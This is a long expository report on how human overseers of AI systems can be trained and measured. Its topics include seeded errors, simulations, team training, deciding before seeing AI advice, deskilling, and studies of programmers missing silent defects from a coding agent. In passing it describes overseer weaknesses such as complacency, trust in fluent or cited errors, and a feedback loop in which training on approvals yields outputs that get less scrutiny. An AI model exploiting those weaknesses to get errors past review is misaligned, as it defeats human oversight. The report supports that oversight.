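Overseers may check a system more carefully if they have seen it fail than if they have only been warned that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* with 24 participants, who ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some participants encountered rare wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could be wrong. Those who had experienced failures later checked significantly more of the relevant data before accepting the aid's advice. Their checking was still incomplete, and the researchers concluded that this training might not prevent complacency altogether. The study mainly measured how much people checked, so it doesn't show how many more errors an overseer would catch.

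Simulation applies the same idea to a whole episode of work. Trainers script a case in which the system fails, and overseers handle it as they would at work. A facilitator then leads a debriefing on what they saw, when they first had doubts and what they could have done sooner. This gives them feedback they seldom get from real cases. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average compared with a control group. The studies came from settings such as medicine and the military and measured many kinds of performance, not detection rates in particular.

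Hawley thinks the most serious problem with simulators is the difficulty of training people for extreme situations, when a system most needs skilled intervention. A trainer can only stage failures that someone has thought of. A crew that rehearses the same few failures will learn another set of drills, so Hawley recommends giving trainees "tough cases" that stretch their understanding of the system.

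Medical educators have begun to adapt these methods to AI. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in the treatment of severe infection, recommends that clinicians train in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with what they find at the bedside. These recommendations are not based on a trial. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the limits of AI and then worked through an exercise with a chatbot.

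### Seeded errors in daily work

Airport security has long planted errors in real work. Threat image projection is software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software tells screeners that the threat was artificial if they flag it, and shows them what they missed if they let the bag through. Either way, the screener also has to check the bag without the false image, since it could contain a real threat.

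An oversight team could do the same by adding known errors to an AI system's output. With one added error for every 50 real outputs, an overseer who reviews 50 outputs a day would have about 200 errors a year to learn from, compared with about ten real ones if 1 in 1,000 outputs is flawed. The employer could also measure the overseer's detection rate much more precisely. If the overseer caught 140 of the 200, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from about 63% to 76%, roughly a third as wide as the interval from a test with 20 flawed outputs.

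People improve at X-ray screening with practice, though some of what they learn is specific to the objects they practise on. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley and colleagues had people search images of cluttered bags for knives over five sessions. Participants' sensitivity (d′) increased and they responded faster. Eye tracking showed that they had become better at recognising a knife when they looked at it, but no better at looking in the right places. Their performance fell when the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives.

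Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter had a more encouraging result with professional screeners in 2007. After training on a computer program that adapted to each person, screeners detected more projected threats at work, including objects they had not trained on. This kind of transfer may require a large and varied library of errors. For AI output, such a library might include wrong numbers, invented sources, missing warnings and sound reasoning from a false premise.

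Seeded errors may also work by making failures less rare. In laboratory experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed many more targets when targets were scarce. Their sensitivity hadn't changed, but they demanded more evidence before reporting a target. Brief periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold when they returned to scarce targets without feedback. If seeding affects overseers in the same way, they will raise more false alarms as well as catch more errors, so an employer has to measure both.

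*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts who were checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, half that of the hypothetical Reviewer A. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A detection rate therefore depends heavily on how obvious the planted errors are, and a manager could improve a team's score by planting bigger ones.

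A KPMG partner, writing in Business Today in October 2026, recommends libraries of cases with seeded errors for reviewers to practise on safely, but offers no data. No published trial appears to have tested whether months of exposure to seeded errors make overseers better at catching an AI system's real errors.

### What seeded errors cost

If an organisation seeds one error for every 50 real outputs, overseers spend only about 2% of their time reviewing the seeded errors. Writing the errors takes longer, because someone who knows the subject has to invent ones that look like the system's own and replace them when the system changes or overseers begin to remember them. The organisation also needs a reliable way to remove each error after the review, so that a planted overdose, for example, doesn't reach a patient's record if an overseer approves it.

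Planted errors may also lead overseers to distrust the system. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people use an AI to produce diagrams and made it fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. An overseer who reads 1,000 real outputs containing one error, plus 20 planted ones, sees 21 times as many errors as the system made. If they judge the system by the errors they see, they will reject a lot of sound work. In the study, errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, so planting only difficult errors might not help. Employers can instead tell overseers the system's real error rate and identify each planted error straight after the decision.

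Overseers may distrust their employer too, especially if planted errors decide who keeps a job. People who expect to be caught missing an error have a reason to flag anything doubtful and to warn one another about the planted ones. The KPMG partner suggests using records of reviewers' work to find out who needs support or more authority, rather than to punish reviewers.

The most serious technical problem is that people learn to recognise the plants. A projected gun may have sharper edges than a real one, and a seeded error may be the only paragraph in a report with a different style. Suppose that an overseer catches 70% of real errors but recognises a third of the seeded ones immediately as plants. If they catch 70% of the rest, their measured detection rate will be:

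1/3 + (2/3 × 70%) = 80%

The employer will overestimate the overseer by 10 points, and the overseer will have practised a skill that is useless on real output. As precautions, the employer can plant errors that the system has actually made and have experts re-examine a random sample of approved output. If the sample shows that overseers catch a much larger share of planted errors than of real ones, they are probably recognising which errors were planted.

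### Training the whole team

None of this helps if an overseer notices an error and doesn't mention it. Aviation addressed this problem with crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, speak up and allow for fatigue. Hospitals have copied it. In 2007 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for former members of the US armed forces, launched a version called Medical Team Training. *The Efficacy of Medical Team Training* (Wolf, Way and Stewart, 2010) describes its use at a San Francisco hospital that had joined as a pilot site the year before.

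The hospital scheduled no elective operations for a day so that everyone from surgeons to support staff could attend the training. They watched videos, practised assertive communication and acted out scenes. After that, the surgeon led a briefing from a checklist before each operation and, as part of it, asked anyone with a concern to tell the team. Afterwards, the team discussed what had gone wrong and scored the case from 1 to 5 before leaving the room. A committee met weekly to fix the problems that teams reported.

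Delays fell from 23% of operations in the first three months to 10% after a year and 8% after two. Problems with handovers between staff fell from 5.4% of cases to 0.3%, and the share of patients given preventive antibiotics on time rose from 85% to 97%. The baseline is weak, because it covers only 112 operations and the programme had already begun. But the hospital's electronic records, which go back to the year before, also show that delays fell, from 32% to 19%. Wolf and colleagues had no comparison hospital, and some of the improvement came from the committee buying equipment and repairing the drug-ordering system rather than from better teamwork.

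*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) compared VHA hospitals that had gone through a team training programme with hospitals that had not yet done so. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18% at the 74 trained hospitals and by 7% at the 34 others. The trained hospitals started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations, compared with 15 at the others, and both groups ended at 14, so some of the larger fall may have been regression to the mean. When the researchers compared similar hospitals, however, the decline was still about 50% greater with training, and mortality fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme.

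This is better evidence of safety than the shorter operating times of familiar surgical teams. But the hospitals did not join at random, and death rates can't show whether teams caught more mistakes or made fewer. An oversight team could still adopt the procedure with little effort, by holding a short briefing on where the system has recently failed and a debriefing on the seeded errors that members missed.

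### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An organisation can also build good habits into the review itself by requiring overseers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and to give a reason for any change. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can accept an answer.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports research in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians did too, particularly when a language model's explanation came first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs meant to make people think about AI advice, including one that required them to decide before seeing it. Compared with simple explanations, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong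 AI advice, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

The order in which physicians and AI give their opinions may matter less for average accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. But an average over all cases can't show how well physicians resisted the AI's mistakes.

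People may also abandon a correct judgement. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 46 physicians' answers with and without a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When a physician had been right unaided and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong advice 92% of the time if they judged that no citation supported it, but only 35% of the time if they judged that one did. Wrong answers with plausible sources may have been harder to recognise, but the result suggests that overseers need practice on errors that come with convincing references.

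Overseers should record their first judgement where the AI can't read it. In Koyuturk's experiment, people's mistakes carried over into the assistant's replies, so an overseer who types in a wrong answer and asks for an opinion may get the same mistake back with better wording.

Another method is to warn overseers about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average of three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A wrong recommendation could well get a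 green light if all three models made the same mistake. The trial did not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the lights, or test whether physicians did any better once the lights were gone.

If overseers had to judge every output independently, they would lose the time that the AI saves. It takes less time to require independent judgements only for outputs that could do grave harm and for a random sample of the others. Whenever the overseer and the AI disagree in that sample, at least one of them is wrong, so the organisation can also use the disagreements as real cases in its next training session.

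## The view that oversight work keeps people from gaining skill

Training on seeded errors only works if overseers know enough about the subject to understand what they missed. Most professionals gained that knowledge by doing routine work, which organisations increasingly hand to AI. The most pessimistic of the five views holds that someone who spends the day approving a machine's drafts never gets the practice that made earlier reviewers competent. This view concerns people who never acquire a skill, which is a separate problem from the loss of existing skills that a study of colonoscopy suggests.

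### Bainbridge's argument

The classic version of this view comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London. It deals mainly with industrial plants, where a computer runs the process and an operator watches it, ready to take over or call a more experienced colleague. The argument has four steps:

1. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. Classroom theory can't replace this, because people don't understand or remember much of it without practical exercises.
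2. Automation takes over normal running, so operators get little of this practice.
3. The operator still has to handle the cases that designers could not work out how to automate. Something has usually gone wrong by then, and putting it right takes unusual actions and more skill than average.
4. The hardest cases therefore go to people who have had the least practice.

Employers may not notice the problem for years. Many operators of automated plants in 1983 had previously run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Calling a supervisor who was equally out of practice would not help.

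Bainbridge also doubted that an unskilled person could even monitor the process. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which requires knowing what the process should be doing.

To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Since a simulator can't reproduce unknown faults, training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get little practice at work.

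The paper draws on studies of process control but doesn't test the argument as a whole. How far the argument applies to AI depends on what the overseer has to do. A radiologist who overrides an AI's reading has to interpret the scan unaided, much like an operator taking over a plant. A manager who can only suspend the system needs less of the underlying skill.

### Agents and their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Much of their case is about tired or inattentive people, but they also think newcomers who use agents for unfamiliar tasks may never develop the basic skills of an expert. When an agent does the work, people have fewer reasons to look for evidence, compare explanations or build knowledge.

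They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on users' approvals, and a tired overseer may approve a plan because it is fluent and easy to skim. Training may then lead the system to produce more such plans, which overseers scrutinise even less.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

- strategic friction, such as having overseers record their own view first or choose when to see the AI's answer;
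- decision design, which includes limits on what an agent may do without approval, automatic checks, and review of related actions together;
- behavioural monitoring, for instance with planted errors or by checking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same;
- training and exercises, including regular work without AI and practice in sceptical reading;
- workload and scheduling, with breaks, shifts and rotation between assisted and unassisted work;
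- role design, so that overseers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving the output, and face no productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

Of these measures, the ones that make people do some of the work themselves are probably the most useful for someone who hasn't learned the job yet. Breaks and automatic checks protect attention but don't teach anyone the subject. Mitchell and colleagues also admit that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

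Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often faster than anyone can follow. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Their position paper contains no new experiment, and much of the evidence it cites concerns simpler tools or relies on people's own reports. It gives good reasons to expect that agents will hinder learning, but does not measure whether they do.

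### Programmers learning a new library

In a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI help stops people from learning what they would need to check AI-written code. The study recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two exercises. All of them could search the web, and half could also use an AI assistant that could write the full solution.

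All participants then took a 27-point quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the library's main concepts. Those who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives 17%. The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Using AI also did not make people significantly faster.

The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned to debug by resolving these errors themselves. The AI may have prevented some of that learning by reducing the number of errors.

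The way people used the assistant made a large difference. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
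| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The two people who got the highest scores had the AI write the code, as the fastest group did, but then asked it questions until they understood the code. Typing out the AI's code by hand gave no clear benefit over pasting it, so thinking about the code seems to matter more than spending time on it. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, so the curious ones might have learned more however they used it.

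Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so even experienced coders seem to have this problem when they must learn something new. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant, because agents require even less from the user, but they did not test this.

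In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so even after clearer warnings. An employer who sets aside time for practice without AI may have to enforce the restriction.

### Giving up on harder problems

AI help may also make people less willing to work through a problem. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

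| Final problems, without AI | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants who had AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers tested people beforehand instead, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance.

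Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. An overseer who gives up on a difficult output may simply approve it. But the study's participants received the same pay however hard they tried, while an overseer usually has some reason to persist.

In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the control group, which never had AI. This is doubtful evidence that hints are harmless, because the groups may not have been comparable. Participants who had access to AI but reported not using it solved 89%, although they had practised unaided, just like the control group. They were probably more able or more motivated in ways that the three easy test problems at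 the start did not reveal, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the point deduction for help to change how much of it people used. Their 124 participants arranged six objects in the order that a set of clues required, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, and then alone again. Each time participants requested help, they learned the correct position of one object and lost part of a point. The help came from a simulated AI that never made a mistake.

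Between the first and last rounds, people without help improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. The evidence that cheap help reduced learning is weak because the difference passed only a lenient statistical test. Accuracy in the last round was about the same in all three groups, but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without help.

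Wu and colleagues also measured the share of their time on a puzzle that people spent working alone before asking for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. This fits the programmers' results, but here too participants chose how to behave.

Wu and colleagues also used people's performance with help to predict how they would do alone. The predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for those who hadn't. A manager who promotes people to oversight because of their AI-assisted output could make the same mistake.

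None of these experiments had people review an AI system's work, though the debugging questions about Trio came close. Each experiment lasted about an hour or less and tested people immediately afterwards.

### The apprenticeship problem

The larger worry is that people early in their careers will lose the work that teaches them to review. Junior programmers learn what ordinary mistakes look like by fixing small bugs, and junior lawyers do so by drafting routine documents. These tasks are often short, common and easy to check, so they are among the first that employers automate. A firm can save money this way for years while its existing reviewers, who learned by doing such work, keep checking the output.

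In an invented example, a team has 20 reviewers who learned the work by hand and catch 70% of flaws. Two of them leave each year, and their replacements, who have only ever supervised AI, catch 50%. The team's average falls by two points a year and reaches 60% after five years. A manager could easily blame each year's fall on chance or harder cases. By the time the trend is obvious, half of the reviewers who could have trained the newcomers have left.

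*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, describes an early stage of this change. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use, because AI answered these questions. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design. Most thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. Seniors may welcome the extra time for difficult questions, but they also see less of what a junior doesn't understand.

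Robotic surgery shows how a profession can lose its usual way of training people. In open surgery, a trainee assists the surgeon and gradually does more of the operation. With a robot, the expert at the console controls the procedure and needs the trainee less, according to the summary of Matthew Beane's 2019 study in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026). Beane observed surgery at five hospitals over two years and conducted interviews at 13 teaching hospitals. He found that the approved ways of learning no longer worked and that only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot.

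The trainees who succeeded found their own ways to learn. They specialised in robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They also rehearsed on simulators and with videos, and took chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. These methods produced some capable surgeons, but their skills were narrower, and a hospital would be unlikely to choose a method that has trainees struggle on patients without close supervision.

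The robot made no surgical decisions, so it isn't an example of AI replacing judgement. Trainees missed out on practice because the expert could manage without them. The same could happen in an office where one senior employee with an AI agent does work that used to need two juniors. Beane studied how people learned and did not measure missed errors, so his results can't show how much worse the untrained majority would be at oversight.

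### Evidence over months and years

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to tell whether AI is changing careers in this way. Controlled trials can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Usage records cover huge numbers of people, but mostly show them applying skills they already have. AI researchers have also paid the subject little attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling.

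Yao's own study covers a longer period than the experiments, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for habits that AI would encourage, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick debugging retries. After the release of ChatGPT, users with more of these habits tended to improve more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in these habits was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a reduction of roughly 6% of the average gain.

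This association was smaller, and could be due to chance, among users who had also qualified for major contests that prohibit AI. Among recent entrants who reached one of these, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, those whose habits had become more AI-like tended to have better team scores. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice.

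That is plausible, but the habits are an uncertain sign of AI use, since programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve. The shift in habits did not coincide closely with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces doesn't enforce a ban on AI in its own contests, so its ratings may not measure unaided skill. The study also concerns competitive programmers solving problems, not employees checking code.

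Yao also summarises a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026), which is closer to ordinary professional work. Among the lawyers who had used AI, only the senior ones outperformed the control group when they later did a task without it. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. AI may have helped some of them learn and let others avoid learning.

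A call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues was more encouraging. According to Yao's summary, workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned something lasting, though this result concerns speed, not mistakes.

### AI that makes people practise

AI doesn't have to take away practice. Yao describes an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on exams taken without AI by 17%. A version designed to give hints also raised practice grades and avoided the loss on the exam, but it did not clearly improve what students could do alone.

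The evidence from chess is more positive. Gaessler and Piezunka found in 2023 that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Yao points out that the computer replaced the opponent, so players still chose their own moves. An oversight team could similarly use AI to generate flawed cases for newcomers to examine, and show them the AI's assessment only after they have given their own.

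### Which skills overseers can do without

Overseers may not need every skill that a machine replaces. A reviewer who understands what a program should do might manage without remembering the exact syntax of each command. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because AI or a web search can easily correct such details.

People may need to learn a skill that a machine can replace before they can learn a more advanced one. Liu and colleagues argue that students who never master fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions. Likewise, a junior accountant who reconciles accounts by hand may be learning to recognize a suspicious entry, even if nobody will ever need accounts reconciled that way again.

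An employer could test whether oversight work keeps people from gaining skill by randomly assigning some newcomers to do a routine task by hand for part of each week while the others only supervise the AI's version. After six months or a year, both groups would review the same outputs, some with errors planted in them. If the groups were about equally good at telling faulty outputs from correct ones (measured by d′), the employer could stop teaching that task by hand. If those who only supervised did worse, the employer would have to weigh the errors they missed against the cost of keeping some of the work manual.

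## Whether experienced overseers catch more errors

The five views disagree about whether overseers catch more errors as they gain experience. If skill comes from using the tool, overseers should miss fewer errors the longer they work with a system. If it depends on domain expertise or on feedback about known errors, a year of approving output may add little. A reliable system may also make overseers complacent, so that they monitor it too little and perform worse. In that case, the most experienced overseers could miss the most errors.

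Anthropic found that people who have used Claude longer succeed slightly more often, but this doesn't show that they catch more errors, because a successful conversation may contain an error that nobody noticed. An October 2026 experiment on programmers tests the question more directly, since the researchers knew where the errors were.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent wrote its code straight into the participant's file, and it produced one of three kinds of output:

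- correct code;
- code with a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks;
- code with a visible failure, which failed the checks and came with a comment that exposed the problem.

Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Each person did two rounds of three tasks, with one output of each kind per round. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

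The silent defects were mistakes that a business could plausibly make. In one task, the code had to add up each member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In another, the agent's code merged two classes in the same room if one began exactly when the other ended. A defect counted as caught only if the participant both found and repaired it.

Participants caught 10 of the 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). The rise remained statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. The rate for each round is imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 16% to 44% for the first and 36% to 67% for the second.

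By the second round, participants had practised three tasks, seen their results and learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One said that after failing a task, they suspected "there might be a trap in the questions". No comparison group did all six tasks without seeing results, so the experiment can't separate the effects of practice, feedback and suspicion.

Participants recognised the defect in 31% of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 54% in the second, but Dissanayake and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, so greater suspicion alone could explain the gain. If, for example, participants also wrongly suspected 5% of correct code in the first round and 15% in the second, their sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they could tell good code from bad, would have been about 1.1 in both rounds.

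Other research suggests that whether people learn from experience with an AI depends partly on whether they see the results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the conversations alone did not make people more wary of the unreliable assistant. Deciding whether to accept an assistant's advice is close to what an overseer does, although each person had only a few conversations.

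Practice may help as well. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for signs of poor quality in software requirements, the documents that set out what a program must do. They did better in their second session than in their first, but those who had used ChatGPT in the first session learned less. The participants were not checking an AI's work, so the result applies to oversight only indirectly.

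### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| | First round, of 36 | Second round, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Repaired a defect by any route | 10 | 18 |

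Nearly everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, so the improvement didn't come from people who had done none in the first round. Many of the extra checks were useless, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to look over its own code. To expose the refund error, a participant had to read the code closely or test a charge together with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Testing a cancelled charge would have seemed sensible but would have missed the error.

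The clearest change was in how participants interpreted evidence. In the first round, they produced evidence of the defect in 15 tasks but failed to recognise the defect in 4 of them. In the second round, they missed it in 1 of 20 such tasks. The increase in recognised defects was statistically significant, but the increases in relevant checks and in evidence that revealed the defect could be due to chance.

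Whether participants caught an error depended more on which error it was than on the round. They caught the refund error in 9 of 12 tasks but the merged classes in only 1 of 12. If an employer tested newcomers on one of these errors and experienced overseers on the other, either group could appear much better, even if both were equally skilled.

### Whether a visible failure keeps people alert

An experienced overseer's alertness may depend on how recently they saw the system fail. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. They seem to have relaxed after a single success.

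The groups are too small for the difference to be reliable. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six. Even if we treat every task as independent, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 29% to 71% for the first group and from almost zero to 41% for the second. The difference was narrowly significant (p = 0.046) in a test that accounted for the repeated tasks, and it remained after adjustment for task difficulty. But if those six people had caught one more defect, an ordinary test on the tasks would give a p-value of about 0.14, which is not significant.

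The paper also leaves one catch unaccounted for. It reports a 40% detection rate for all 35 defects that followed a visible failure in the same round, or 14 catches, but the two groups add up to 13.

Another reason for doubt is that participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a failure made people alert for a while and the effect then wore off, detection should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Either a success after a failure makes people less careful than they were at the start, or chance explains much of the drop. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

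### Programming skill, agent experience and confidence

Participants who knew Python better caught more silent defects. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are based on few people. The six beginners caught two of 12 defects, and the seven advanced programmers caught eight of 14.

In a study of 36 people, those who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI agents did not catch significantly more defects than those who seldom did. Python proficiency had a correlation of 0.34 with catching defects, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.60. These results weakly favour the view that domain expertise matters more than tool experience, but they can't establish it. If the correlation for agent experience was close to zero, its interval would run from about −0.33 to 0.33, which overlaps heavily with the interval for Python proficiency.

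Participants also rated both kinds of experience themselves, and all their earlier experience was with tools other than this agent. The learning-by-doing view is mainly about getting to know one system's faults, and participants had six tasks in which to learn this agent's faults.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed after participants saw their first results, going from 4.17 to 4.09. It was 4.08 on the task with the merged classes, where all but one person missed the error.

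People were better at judging how carefully they had checked, at least compared with their own usual standard. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost one point more thorough on the one they caught. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. Slower reviewers are not necessarily better, since people who took longer did worse in the experiment on software requirements.

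### What experienced users of Claude Code do

The programmers worked with their agent for an afternoon at most, but many people have now used one for hundreds of sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how Claude Code users change with experience. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

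Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent next stops.

Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. In its view, newcomers rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have a better sense of when to intervene. Their supervision would then be better targeted, since an overseer who stops reading routine commands has more attention left for the decisions that matter.

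The same figures are also consistent with growing complacency. After hundreds of sessions without a disaster, users may have stopped reading what they approve and begun approving everything because it was easier. They would still interrupt when the agent was slow or doing something they didn't want, but miss more of the errors that look like good work.

### Why interruption counts cannot decide

Interruptions could rise from 5% to 9% of turns solely because more sessions use automatic approval, even if nobody's judgement improved and nobody changed how they supervise in either mode. For example, users might interrupt 21% of turns in sessions with automatic approval and 1% in other sessions. If all sessions have the same number of turns, users would interrupt 5% of turns overall when 20% of sessions have automatic approval, and 9% when 40% do.

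Users also interrupt for reasons other than finding an error. According to Anthropic, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help to carry on alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Even the first category includes both caught errors and information the user had forgotten to give.

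The next table shows how the same number of interruptions can occur with opposite results. The interruption totals match Anthropic's percentages, but the other figures are invented. Each user supervises 1,000 turns, 20 of which contain a serious error.

| | New user | Experienced, with better aim | Experienced, but complacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Errors caught by interrupting | 6 | 14 | 4 |
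| Errors caught by refusing approval | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 80% | 25% |

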